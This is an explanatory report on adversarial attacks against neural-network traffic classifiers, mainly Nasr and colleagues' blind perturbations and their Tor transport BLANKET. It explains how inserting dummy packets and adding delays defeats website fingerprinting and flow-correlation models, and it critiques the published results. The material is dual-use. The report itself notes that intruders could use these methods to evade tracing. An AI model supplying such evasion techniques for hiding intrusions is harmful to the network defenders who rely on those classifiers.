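# Adversarial perturbations against neural network traffic classifiers

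## How neural networks read network flows, and how a flow can be altered

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from the pattern of network traffic rather than from its contents. Anyone who can watch a connection can record each packet's timing, direction and size. These are often enough to identify the website, application or tunnelling tool behind an encrypted connection, and the most accurate methods use neural networks trained on recorded examples. However, small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers have applied such changes to network traffic, partly to protect people from surveillance and censorship and partly to test how far network operators can trust their own classifiers.

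A flow is the sequence of packets sent over one network connection. In this report, the observer is the party that runs a classifier on the traffic, such as an eavesdropper, a censor or a network operator. The perturber is the party that alters the traffic to mislead the classifier. Most papers write "attacker" or "adversary" instead, which is confusing because "attacker" means the eavesdropper in work on surveillance but whoever changes the input in work on fooling neural networks.

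The perturber may well be the person whose privacy is at stake, or someone helping them. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2021) note in a footnote to *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations* that their "adversary" need not be malicious. In one of their settings, an Internet provider tries to unmask users of an anonymity network, and a benign relay perturbs the traffic to shield them. But security staff also use this kind of analysis to trace intruders who hide behind a chain of intermediate machines, and those intruders have a reason to disguise their traffic.

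### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption now hides much of a web connection, but not the size and timing of its traffic. A draft on website fingerprinting from the IRTF, the research counterpart of the body that sets Internet standards, covers connections that use TLS 1.3 (the current web encryption protocol), encrypted domain name look-ups and an encrypted server name. It lists what an eavesdropper can still see, including the size and timing of the look-ups and of the application's own traffic, and the further connections that a page opens as it loads. The standard for encrypting the server name was published only in March 2026, according to the RFC Editor's notice *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026), and it does not hide the timing of the traffic that follows.

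Tor, the anonymity network used for experiments in much of this research, hides more than ordinary encryption does. It passes a user's traffic through three relays, so that no single relay learns both who the user is and where the traffic is going. It also packs data into cells of a fixed 512 bytes, which makes packet lengths less revealing. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) reports that an early attempt to recognise sites on Tor from the frequencies of packet lengths reached only 3% accuracy among 775 sites. Packet timing and direction remain visible because hiding them would slow traffic. *DeepCorr* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2018) explains that Tor's relays leave timing undisguised to avoid slowing ordinary browsing. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Tor had about 10,000 relays and 3 million daily users in May 2026, still lists packet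 timing and size among the things an eavesdropper can observe.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers that infer the topic of a user's question to a chatbot from the sizes and timings of the encrypted packets that carry the streamed answer.

### Two tasks for the observer

In website fingerprinting, an observer tries to identify the site a user is visiting from the pattern of the encrypted traffic. The observer needs to watch the traffic at only one point between the user and the first Tor relay, so an Internet provider or someone listening on the same wireless network could do it. The observer visits a list of sites many times, records a trace of each visit, and trains a classifier on the traces, then runs the classifier on the user's traffic.

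Sirinam and Juarez built such a classifier, Deep Fingerprinting, as a convolutional neural network, a design from image recognition that slides small learned filters along its input. It identified 95 sites with 98.3% accuracy, using 1,000 recorded visits to each. That figure is for a "closed world", in which the user visits only sites on the observer's list. In an "open world", the user may go anywhere, and the observer must also recognise when a trace matches none of the monitored sites. Even the open-world experiments make the observer's task easier than it would be in practice, because they use home pages and assume that someone has already separated the visit from the user's other traffic. Bhat, Lu and colleagues (2018) add in *Var-CNN* that changing page content, varying latency and background downloads could all make real traffic differ from the training data.

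Flow correlation is a different problem, in which an observer watches two places and decides whether a flow at one and a flow at the other are two ends of the same connection. On Tor, a correct match links a user to their destination. The observer needs no list of sites. Nasr and colleagues trained the DeepCorr model to recognise how Tor distorts a flow in transit, and it performed about as well on circuits and destinations absent from its training data as on familiar ones.

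Against website fingerprinting, the perturber is typically the user's own Tor software together with the first relay, because the user's software controls only outgoing packets and needs the relay to alter incoming ones. Against flow correlation, the perturber is a relay, or a pair of relays, handling other people's traffic.

### From packets to numbers

A neural network takes a fixed-length list of numbers, so the observer has to choose how to represent a flow as numbers. The simplest choice is to record only the direction of each packet, as Deep Fingerprinting does, with +1 for a packet leaving the user and −1 for a packet arriving. Sirinam and Juarez fixed the length at 5,000 entries. They filled shorter traces with zeros and cut the 8,121 of their 95,000 traces that were longer. They also tried adding packet lengths and saw no noticeable gain.

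Neural networks receive timing as a vector of inter-packet delays, the times between consecutive packets. Var-CNN, a system by Bhat and colleagues, contains one network for packet directions and an identical one for delays. On 100 sites with 90 visits each, the direction network reached 96% accuracy and the delay network 93%. Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed timing because it ranked between 40th and 70th in importance in a study of hand-designed features. The Var-CNN results show that delays alone can identify the site a flow came from, so a perturbation that disguises only the directions leaves much of the identifying information intact.

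Var-CNN also takes a short table of summary statistics:

- the total number of packets, the number incoming and the number outgoing;
- the incoming and outgoing packets as shares of the total;
- the total transmission time and the average time per packet.

These seven numbers alone gave only 35% accuracy. Bhat and colleagues attached them to both networks during training, which raised accuracy by about a percentage point, and then averaged the two networks' outputs.

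DeepCorr compares two flows, so its input is a grid. Each flow has four rows, which record packet delays and packet sizes in each direction, making eight rows in total. In the main experiments, each row holds 300 entries. The rows alternate between the flows so that the first layer of filters covers matching rows together, for example the upstream delays of both flows. Sizes are worth including because the traffic on the far side of Tor is ordinary web traffic, no longer in fixed-size cells.

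Other classifiers decide early in a flow. *NetGuise* (2026) tries to mislead one that stands in for a censor's classifier and uses the size, direction and inter-packet delay of the first 30 packets. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, was 97.2% on unaltered traffic. *Adversarial Network Traffic* (2020) divides classifiers into three types, which classify single packets, the contents of flows, or flows as time series. Only the time-series type relies on patterns alone.

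### Confidence scores and thresholds

What comes out of the network is a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for each class or for a possible match. In the two-class case the arithmetic is short. The network computes a single number, the logit margin z, which is positive when the evidence favours the first class and negative when it favours the second. A function called the logistic sigmoid turns the margin into a score:

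score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A margin of 2.0 gives a score of 0.88. If a perturber alters the flow so that the margin falls by 2.5, to −0.5, the score drops to 0.38. An observer who chooses whichever class scores above one half would then choose the other class. If the margin falls by only 1.0, the score drops to 0.73 and the observer's choice stays the same, but with less confidence.

The value of that weaker result depends on the observer's decision threshold, the score a flow must exceed before the observer acts on it. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.73 still counts as a match. With a threshold of 0.8, the observer would have acted on the original flow but does not act on the altered one.

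Observers have good reason to set thresholds high, because doing so reduces false alarms. In a large open-world test, Bhat and colleagues raised Var-CNN's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The share of monitored visits it identified correctly fell from 98.01% to 93.68%, and the share of other sites it wrongly flagged fell from 0.36% to 0.10%. With 100,000 unmonitored sites in the test, false alarms dropped from 360 to 100. A higher threshold also makes evasion easier, because a perturbation doesn't have to lower the classifier's confidence as much to bring a flow below the threshold.

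### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the explanation that much later work starts from. In a simple linear classifier, the margin is a weighted sum of the input features. Shifting every feature by the same tiny amount ε, each in the direction that lowers the margin, lowers it by ε × m × n, where n is the number of features and m the average size of a weight. With 500 features, an average weight size of 0.1 and a shift of 0.05, the margin falls by 2.5, which is the drop that flipped the answer above. Each change is small, but they all move the margin the same way, so their combined effect grows with the number of features.

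Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation often has almost no effect because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, its effects on the network's output cancel on average. Tor's congestion already alters packet timings heavily, yet DeepCorr still matches flows. Someone perturbing the traffic hopes to prevent this matching by choosing delays that are smaller than those caused by congestion.

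Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and proposed the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss, which training minimizes. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each feature, how the loss changes as that feature rises. The perturber keeps only the signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result η to x. Computing η takes one pass through the network. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.25, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%, and the classifier's average confidence was 79.3%.

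The formula is untargeted, meaning it aims for any wrong class. A targeted version picks the wrong class in advance and takes a step that lowers the loss for that class. Both versions favor speed over quality, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was not designed to find the smallest possible change. Taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one produces better results.

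### Why pixel methods do not carry over to packets

Images are easy to alter because a program can raise or lower each pixel independently. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes keeping the result valid by clipping pixel values to the permitted range, such as 0 to 255, which works because any grid of numbers in that range is an image.

Many lists of numbers do not correspond to any possible flow. Suppose four packets reach a relay at 0, 10, 15 and 55 milliseconds (ms), so that the inter-packet delays are 10, 5 and 40. The relay holds the second packet for 4 ms and sends it at 14. This one action changes two features. The first delay grows from 10 to 14, and the second shrinks from 5 to 1 because the third packet still leaves at 15. To lengthen the first delay and keep the other delays unchanged, the perturber would have to hold every later packet for 4 ms as well.

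Suppose the gradient sign method, applied to the three delays with ε at 4 ms, changes them to 6, 9 and 44 ms. The first delay is impossible because the relay would have to send the second packet at 6 ms, and the packet does not arrive until 10 ms. A relay can postpone packets but never advance them, so the running total of the changes to the delays can never fall below zero. The changes in the first example, +4, −4 and 0, have running totals of 4, 0 and 0, so they are possible. The changes −4, +4 and +4 break the rule at the first step. Packet order also limits the changes. If the relay held the second packet for 6 ms, until 16 ms, it would have to delay the third packet too, or the third would overtake the second.

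Packet sizes and counts are also constrained. A perturber can add bytes to a packet but cannot freely shrink it, because the application needs its data to arrive. Removing a packet breaks the application for the same reason. Summary statistics must agree with each other. The incoming and outgoing shares must add up to one, and any change to the total number of packets must change the incoming count, the outgoing count, or both.

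Researchers call a perturbation realizable when it corresponds to a valid packet sequence that the perturber could send. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that two separate research groups found that methods made for continuous inputs, such as images, produced infeasible examples on network security data. A high success rate on raw feature vectors is therefore weak evidence about live traffic, because some of the successes may come from flows that cannot exist. Nasr and colleagues addressed this problem with what they call a remapping function, which converts the computed perturbation into a valid flow before it reaches the classifier.

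A perturbation to an image can also be judged small if a person cannot see it, but people do not look at packets that way. A perturbation to traffic is limited by how much it slows the user's connection and how much data it adds, and sometimes by the need to keep the flow looking typical of its protocol so that the disguise does not attract attention.

### Delay, pad, insert

Under these restrictions, the perturber can only delay a packet, pad it with extra bytes, or insert a dummy packet with no real content. The table shows the effect of each change on the four-packet flow, assuming the first packet is an outgoing request and the other three are the incoming reply. The packet sizes are invented.

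| | Original flow | Second packet delayed by 4 ms | Fourth packet padded to 1,400 bytes | Outgoing 200-byte dummy inserted at 12 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | +1, −1, −1, −1 | +1, −1, −1, −1 | +1, −1, −1, −1 | +1, −1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Inter-packet delays (ms) | 10, 5, 40 | 14, 1, 40 | 10, 5, 40 | 10, 2, 3, 40 |
| Sizes (bytes) | 200, 1400, 1400, 600 | 200, 1400, 1400, 600 | 200, 1400, 1400, 1400 | 200, 1400, 200, 1400, 600 |
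| Incoming share of packets | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Average time per packet (ms) | 13.75 | 13.75 | 13.75 | 11.00 |

Padding has no effect on a classifier that ignores sizes, and on Tor the extra bytes must come in whole cells. A delay changes only the timing features, unless it is long enough for an incoming and an outgoing packet to swap places. Insertion affects every input representation and pushes each later entry one position along, so one dummy packet near the start of a trace can change many entries of the direction sequence. Since a perturber cannot reverse the direction of an existing packet, insertion is the main way to mislead a direction-based model such as Deep Fingerprinting. DeepCorr uses delays and sizes, so it is also vulnerable to padding and delays.

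### What the perturber knows

The gradient sign method needs the model's gradient, so it assumes a white-box perturber, one who knows the model's parameters. Few people who want to evade surveillance have a copy of the observer's classifier. The usual justification for studying this case anyway, given by NIST, is that it shows how a system performs against the worst adversary it could face.

A black-box perturber does not know the model's parameters but may still be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. If the model returns confidence scores, the perturber can estimate the gradient from how the scores change with the input. If it returns only a final label, the search is harder. A censor that silently passes or blocks a connection reveals at most the label. According to NIST, recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, though making 1,000 trial connections is less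 practical than making 1,000 calls to a cloud service.

The other route is to train a surrogate model that stands in for the target, which the perturber cannot inspect. The perturber crafts white-box perturbations on the surrogate and applies them to the target. Transferability is how often a perturbation crafted on one model also misleads another. Training the surrogate requires suitable data, which is easy to get in website fingerprinting because the perturber can visit the sites and record the traffic, just as the observer does.

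Knowledge of the flow matters as much as knowledge of the model. Some methods compute a perturbation from the whole flow, including packets that have not yet been sent. Nasr and colleagues consider these methods unusable in typical traffic analysis, because a relay cannot know what packets someone else's connection will carry next. This objection is strong for live traffic but much weaker for laboratory tests on recorded flows. A causal method acts on each packet based only on the packets seen so far. Nasr and colleagues instead use a blind adversarial perturbation, which they compute in advance to work on flows they have not seen.

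### How studies measure the result

For website fingerprinting and similar tasks, the usual measure is the attack success rate. This is the share of perturbed flows that the classifier assigns to any wrong class in an untargeted attack, or to the class the perturber chose in a targeted one. Nasr and colleagues compare the classifier's prediction with the true label, so mistakes it would have made anyway count as successes. This hardly matters for a model with 98% accuracy, but it would inflate the result for a poor classifier.

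Accuracy is a poor measure of flow correlation, because nearly all pairs of flows are unrelated and a model that never declared a match would be right almost every time. Researchers instead report the true positive rate, which is the share of genuine pairs that the observer matches, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unrelated pairs that it matches by mistake. *Early-MFC* (2025) notes that raising the threshold to cut false matches also loses some genuine ones. Researchers therefore usually fix the false positive rate at a very low value and report the highest true positive rate the model can reach there, as *Tracing the Chain* (2026) does. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, DeepCorr found 62% of genuine pairs with 100 packets per flow, about 80% with 300, and 95% with 450. A perturber succeeds by lowering the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.

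Even a false positive rate of one in a thousand produces many false matches when an observer compares millions of pairs. Hong and colleagues simulated an observer running its own Tor relays and estimated that, in one setting, it would see 13,889 flows on the entry side and 36,300 on the exit side. These form about 504 million possible pairs, of which 352 are genuine. An observer with DeepCorr's rates would find about 280 of the genuine pairs, along with roughly 500,000 false matches. Hong and colleagues summarise performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and precision means the share of declared matches that are genuine. Their own system scored 0.96 in a test with about 200,000 flow pairs and 0.53 when genuine pairs were as rare as in the simulation. An observer at this scale has to set an extremely high threshold to get usable results, so a perturbation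 that only slightly lowers the confidence score could be enough to hide a match.

The last measure is overhead, the extra bytes, packets or time that a perturbation adds, and studies define it differently. It helps to separate data overhead from delay, because a method can add a lot of one and little of the other. Sirinam and Juarez measured existing defences against website fingerprinting and found that WTF-PAD added 64% to the data sent and no delay, since it only inserts dummy packets. BuFLO, which forces traffic towards a constant rate, added 246% to the data and 137% to the loading time.

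## Inserting dummy packets to mislead website fingerprinting

When Sirinam and Juarez published Deep Fingerprinting in 2018, they suggested that a defence might use adversarial examples against it. They said the main obstacle was that Tor's software does not have the rest of a trace in advance. In 2019, *Statistical Privacy for Streaming Traffic* tried adversarial examples on streaming traffic and Mockingbird tried them on website visits, but both methods require the pattern of a flow before they can perturb it.

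Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020) removed that requirement in *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*. Their preprint started this line of work, and they say they were the first to mislead neural networks by perturbing live traffic. The final version appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021 and added BLANKET, an implementation for Tor. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, described a system that also inserts dummy packets in patterns that do not depend on the flow.

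The blind method can change delays and sizes too, but against classifiers that read only directions it inserts dummy packets.

### One perturbation for all flows

The gradient sign method starts from a particular flow and computes a change for it. A blind perturber has no particular flow to start from, only a collection of sample flows recorded earlier. Nasr and colleagues therefore look for a single perturbation δ that misleads the classifier f on as many of the samples as possible:

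maximise over δ: Σ l( f(x + δ), f(x) )

The sum runs over the sample flows x. The loss l measures how far the classifier's output on the perturbed flow is from its output on the original. Since δ is the same in every term, a change that raises the loss on one flow but lowers it as much on another leaves the sum unchanged, so the optimized δ exploits weaknesses that many flows share.

Image researchers had already computed universal perturbations of this kind. However, a single fixed pattern is risky in traffic, because an observer who works out what it is can train the classifier to recognise it. Nasr and colleagues replace δ with a generator G, a small neural network that takes random numbers z and returns a perturbation G(z). New random numbers give a new perturbation, so the search is now for a good generator:

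maximise over G: E_z [ Σ l( f(x + G(z)), f(x) ) ]

E_z stands for the average over random draws of z. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, a generator also misled classifiers more often than a fixed vector did. The formula does not reward variety, so a generator that ignored z and always returned the same pattern could score just as well. They checked for this by producing 5,000 perturbations. For the flow-correlation model DeepCorr, they show that these differed from one another and were similarly effective, but they show no such comparison for dummy packets.

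### Enforcing the rules of traffic

Adding the generator's output G(z) directly to a direction sequence x can produce invalid entries. For example, adding 0.3 to an entry of −1 gives −0.7, which does not represent a packet. The method therefore passes the original flow and the generator's output through its remapping function M, which returns a valid flow. Because M is part of the training, the classifier receives only remapped flows, and the generator learns which perturbations still work after remapping.

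Some requirements are a matter of degree. For example, added delays should resemble ordinary network jitter, but no single delay violates this requirement. The method handles such requirements with a regulariser R, a penalty that grows as the perturbation departs from what the perturber wants. Nasr and colleagues describe a regulariser for timing but not for dummy packets, where M sets how many packets the perturber may insert.

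Training software minimises, so an implementation turns the objective into a cost J. For an untargeted perturbation the loss has to rise, so it enters with a minus sign:

J = −average of l( f(M(x, G(z))), f(x) ) + R(G(z))

For a perturbation aimed at a chosen class t, the classifier's output has to move towards t, so the loss measured against t has to fall:

J = average of l( f(M(x, G(z))), t ) + R(G(z))

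The pseudo-code in both versions of the paper appears to have these two lines swapped. Its branch for a chosen target class contains the untargeted cost, and its other branch refers to a target class that does not exist in that case. Following it literally in a targeted run would push flows away from their own class but not towards any particular class. The paper's full objective also adds R to a quantity to be maximised, which would reward the generator for breaking the soft requirements. The signs given here are based on each term's purpose.

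Each training step draws a batch of sample flows and some random numbers, generates a perturbation, remaps it, runs the classifier and adjusts the generator to lower J. The classifier stays fixed. The generator has one hidden layer of 500 units and one output for each of the 5,000 positions in the classifier's input. It trains for ten passes over the data.

### From scores to dummy packets

To insert packets, the perturber treats the generator's outputs as scores, one for each position in the flow. The remapping function picks the n positions whose scores have the largest absolute values, where n is the number of dummy packets allowed. At each of these positions, it inserts an outgoing packet (+1) if the score is positive and an incoming packet (−1) otherwise, and shifts the packets that follow.

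The table shows an invented example in which a classifier reads eight packets and a perturber may insert two. The two largest scores in absolute value are 0.9 at position 3 and −0.7 at position 6, so an outgoing dummy goes at position 3 and an incoming one at position 6. Inserting the dummies from left to right leaves each at its chosen position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
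| Generator's scores | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Flow A | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flow A with dummies | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Flow B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Flow B with dummies | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient at each entry | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Scores after one step | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

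Inserting two dummies into flow A changes three entries of the classifier's input. The insertions push the user's second request from position 5 to position 7. The last two packets still travel to the user, but they are now past the end of the classifier's input. Flow B receives the same two dummies at the same positions, since the perturber chose them independently of both flows.

The selection step has no useful gradient for training the generator. If the score at position 6 moves from −0.70 to −0.69, the same two positions are still selected, with the same signs. The perturbed flow and the loss therefore stay the same, so the derivative is zero. A larger change in the scores eventually alters the ranking, and a dummy then jumps to a new position. Because the derivative is zero almost everywhere, ordinary training would not improve the generator.

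Nasr and colleagues put a substitute in its place. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the entries of the perturbed flow, as if those entries could take any value, and add it up over the batch. They then use this sum, position by position, as though it were the gradient for the scores. Suppose that in the invented case it comes out as in the second-to-last row. An untargeted perturber wants the loss to rise, and adding the gradient to the scores gives the last row. The two largest values are now at positions 3 and 7, so the incoming dummy moves from position 6 to position 7. (In real training the correction goes into the generator's weights, in much smaller steps.)

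The substitute is only a rough guide, because the gradient at position 7 measures the effect of changing that one entry, while a real insertion also moves every later packet. Using it is justified because the resulting perturbations work.

Most traces in Deep Fingerprinting's dataset end before position 5,000, but the generator scores every position, including the zeros after the last real packet. Nasr and colleagues do not explain what happens when a chosen position falls among those zeros. No real flow could produce a dummy packet surrounded by zeros, because each packet Tor sends takes the next place in the sequence.

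### Results on directions

Nasr and colleagues converted the published code of Deep Fingerprinting and Var-CNN to another software library and retrained both classifiers. Their Deep Fingerprinting recognised the 95 sites with 92% accuracy, compared with the 98.3% that Sirinam and Juarez reported. Their Var-CNN, which received only packet directions in this test, reached 93%. Mistakes on unaltered flows count as successes for the perturber, so the success rates start from about 8% for Deep Fingerprinting and 7% for Var-CNN.

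The table gives the share of test flows that each classifier misclassified in the way the perturber wanted. "Easiest" and "hardest" refer to the target classes that were easiest and hardest to make the classifier choose.

| Dummies inserted | Deep Fingerprinting, untargeted | Easiest target | Hardest target | Var-CNN, untargeted | Easiest target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% | 76.1% | 68.3% | 53.2% |
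| 100 | 49.6% | 77.6% | 13.2% | 80.3% | 76.5% | 66.8% |
| 500 | 91.8% | 97.1% | 47.8% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 81.7% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 100% | 67.0% | 98.2% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 2,000 | 97.7% | 100% | 89.4% | 99.0% | 100% | 97.6% |

With 500 dummies, Deep Fingerprinting correctly classified only 8% of visits. Var-CNN was far more vulnerable to small numbers of dummies, misclassifying three quarters of the flows after 20 insertions. Nasr and colleagues do not explain the difference. The Var-CNN figures may come from a test on a handful of sites, which would explain why every target class they name in those results has a single-digit number and why the lowest success rates for particular pairs of sites are all multiples of ten.

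The attack's success depends heavily on the target class. Nasr and colleagues write that they could make the classifier assign every input to a target class at 25% overhead, the figure they give for 1,000 dummy packets. That is true of the easiest target class, but with the hardest, Deep Fingerprinting assigned a third of the flows to other classes.

The table also shows, surprisingly, that a targeted perturbation can cause more misclassification than an untargeted one. With 100 dummies, targeting the easiest class sent 77.6% of flows there. Only about one flow in 95 belongs to that class, so at least 76% of all flows were misclassified, compared with 49.6% for the untargeted perturbation with the same number of dummies. The untargeted figures for Deep Fingerprinting therefore understate what a perturber could do with the same budget. The loss function may explain this. Deep Fingerprinting's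 loss keeps growing as a wrong answer becomes more confident, so an untargeted generator can keep raising it on flows that are already misclassified. A targeted generator gains almost nothing from a flow once the classifier confidently puts it in the chosen class, so training concentrates on the rest.

The average success rate may matter less to a user than the rate for the site they are visiting. Nasr and colleagues also trained perturbations for one site at a time, counting any misclassification as a success. For some sites, 20 dummy packets were enough to make Deep Fingerprinting misclassify every visit. The hardest site to disguise was misclassified in 4% of visits with 500 dummies, 29% with 1,000 and 94.7% with 2,000. A setting that worked on more than 90% of visits overall would have given little protection to someone visiting that site.

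The exact numbers call for caution for two reasons. First, Nasr and colleagues report a success rate of 49.6% after 100 insertions in their main results, but their section on countermeasures lists the ordinary Deep Fingerprinting model's accuracy as 28%, which implies a success rate of 72%. The two sets of results agree at 500 insertions. Second, the stated overheads of 2.04%, 11.11%, 25% and 66.66% for 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 dummies match the formula n / (5,000 − n), where n is the number of dummies, which assumes that every flow fills the classifier's whole input. (The formula gives 0.40% for 20 dummies, so the printed 0.04% is probably a misprint.) On a page of 2,000 packets, 1,000 dummies would add 50%, twice the stated overhead.

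### Transfer to a different network

All of these results assume a white-box perturber. Nasr and colleagues also tested perturbations made without access to the observer's model. They trained a generator against Deep Fingerprinting as a surrogate, then applied its perturbations to an earlier website fingerprinting network by Rimmer and colleagues. Both are convolutional networks that take packet directions as input, but the earlier one is shallower, with one convolutional layer per block instead of two.

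Transferability was measured as the number of perturbed flows that the target model misclassified, divided by the number that the surrogate misclassified. Only flows that both models had classified correctly before perturbation were counted. If the surrogate misclassified 450 of 1,000 such flows and the target misclassified 138, the ratio would be about 31%.

| Dummies inserted | Transfer ratio |
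|---|---|
| 100 | 30.65% |
| 500 | 85.90% |
| 1,000 | 96.53% |

The ratio is higher than the share of flows that the target misclassifies, because the surrogate does not misclassify every flow. Multiplying the ratio by the surrogate's misclassification rates gives rough estimates of that share of about 15%, 79% and 92%. A black-box perturber with 100 dummies would have achieved little, while one with 1,000 would have done nearly as well as a white-box perturber.

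This test favoured the perturber because both models learned from the same recordings of the same 95 sites. A real observer's classifier would learn from a different list of sites, recorded at another time and place, and the experiment did not measure how well the perturbations would still transfer under those conditions.

### BLANKET, the Tor implementation

BLANKET is a pluggable transport, an add-on that changes how Tor traffic looks between a user and a bridge. A bridge is a Tor relay that serves as the user's first hop. Both ends have to run the software because each can insert dummy packets only into the traffic it sends.

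At the start of a session, the user's software runs the generator to produce a set of perturbation vectors. The two ends must share these vectors and a pair of encryption keys before the perturbed traffic begins. The current version exchanges them outside the Tor connection, by email for example, although Nasr and colleagues say Tor's normal handshake could carry them. The sender then inserts dummies filled with random data, which encryption makes indistinguishable from real packets to anyone watching the traffic between the two ends. The receiver uses the shared vectors to find and remove the dummies, so the next relay receives ordinary Tor traffic.

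Training the generator took five hours on one graphics card. Training happens once per installation, before any browsing, so it does not slow the connection.

Nasr and colleagues probably produced the direction results by editing recorded sequences, not by using live BLANKET connections, because the results are identical to those in the 2020 preprint, which does not mention BLANKET. Dummies are harder to place in live traffic because the perturbation specifies positions in a sequence that mixes both directions, and packets spend time in transit. The user, the bridge and an observer between them can therefore see outgoing and incoming packets in different orders, so a dummy meant for position 300 may reach the observer at position 297 or 304. Nasr and colleagues do not discuss how much this reduces the perturbation's effect on the classifier.

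### The comparison with older defences

Nasr and colleagues conclude that their method is far better than two established defences, WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie. WTF-PAD fills long gaps in the traffic with dummy packets. Walkie-Talkie makes the browser and server take turns sending, then pads the traffic so that visits to two different sites look the same. Nasr and colleagues report that WTF-PAD cuts Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy to 3% at 64% overhead, Walkie-Talkie cuts it to 5% at 31%, and their own method cuts it to 1% at 25%.

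Sirinam and Juarez found that Deep Fingerprinting still identified 90.7% of visits under the WTF-PAD defence and 49.7% under the Walkie-Talkie defence. *Tik-Tok* (2019), a study of packet timing in website fingerprinting, cites these results as 90% and under 50%.

The most likely explanation is retraining. Sirinam and Juarez trained the classifier on defended traffic, as an observer who knew about the defence would. The figures of 3% and 5% would make sense for a classifier trained only on ordinary traffic, but Nasr and colleagues do not describe how they obtained them. If so, the comparison is at least even, since they also tested their own perturbations against a classifier trained on ordinary traffic, and the advantage of their method is mostly lower overhead. The 1% figure matches making the classifier label every visit as the single easiest target site, so that it is correct only for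 visits to that site. The untargeted version left 4.3% accuracy at the same overhead, slightly more than the 3% they give for WTF-PAD.

Their comparison on Var-CNN has a similar flaw. They compare their result with an accuracy of 88.8% under WTF-PAD, but in the table by Bhat and colleagues that number is a true positive rate from an open-world test, while the perturbation results count errors among known sites. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) describes this as a general problem in the field, where studies differ so much in their data, observers and measures that their results are hard to compare directly.

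Unlike BLANKET, Walkie-Talkie pairs each site with another and makes their traffic match, so an observer who relies on the usual features can do no better than guess between the two, however much training data they have. Deep Fingerprinting came close to that limit, and the correct site was among its two highest-scoring guesses 98.44% of the time. However, Walkie-Talkie users need an up-to-date database of traffic patterns for other sites, which BLANKET does not require.

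A blind perturbation offers no comparable limit, because it exploits the patterns that a particular model has learned. *Statistical Privacy for Streaming Traffic* had already reported in 2019 that adversarial samples worked less well once the observer changed classifiers or trained on the samples. *DeTorrent* (2024), which presents a later defence, raises the same objection for Tor, where an observer will probably have access to the defence software and can record traffic it has altered and train a new classifier on the recordings.

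## Small delays against models that match flows

BLANKET can delay packets as well as insert dummy ones. Delays suit attacks on flow correlation because correlation models depend heavily on timing and Tor's relays already delay packets unevenly. Nasr and colleagues tested delays mainly on DeepCorr, their own model from 2018.

### How DeepCorr scores a pair

DeepCorr passes its eight-row grid through two layers of filters. The first layer has 2,000 filters, each two rows high and 30 packets wide, which compare the four pairs of matching rows one pair at a time. The second layer has 1,000 filters that span all four results, so it can combine evidence from timing and size. Three more layers turn the second layer's output into a confidence score.

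Nasr and colleagues trained the model on genuine pairs, labelled 1, and on 199 unrelated pairs for each entry flow, labelled 0. The model scores every pair separately, and one entry flow can match several exit flows or none.

### Why the threshold matters so much

Suppose an observer records N flows entering Tor and the N matching flows leaving it. There are N genuine pairs and N × (N − 1) unrelated ones. If TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

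false matches per genuine match = FPR × (N − 1) / TPR

DeepCorr's true and false positive rates stayed about the same however many flows Nasr and colleagues tested, so the ratio of false matches to genuine ones grows in proportion to the number of flows on each side. Their 2021 paper reports a true positive rate of 79% on unperturbed traffic at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 flows on each side, an observer would find 395 genuine matches and about 25 false ones. With 25,000 flows on each side, the same model and threshold would produce 19,750 genuine matches and about 62,500 false ones.

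Most of the larger observer's matches are false even at this strict threshold, so a perturbation's effect at looser thresholds is a poor way to judge how well it protects people from such an observer.

### Capping the delays

For timing, the generator outputs one change for each inter-packet delay, and the remapping function limits the mean of the changes to μ and their standard deviation to σ. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the generator's output G(z), and x holds the original delays, the function computes

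d = G(z) − max(m − μ, 0) − min(m + μ, 0)

new delays = x + d × min(s, σ) / s

The first line shifts all the changes by the same amount if their mean is below −μ or above μ. The second shrinks them if they are too spread out. Unlike the selection of dummy positions, both steps have a useful gradient, so ordinary training works.

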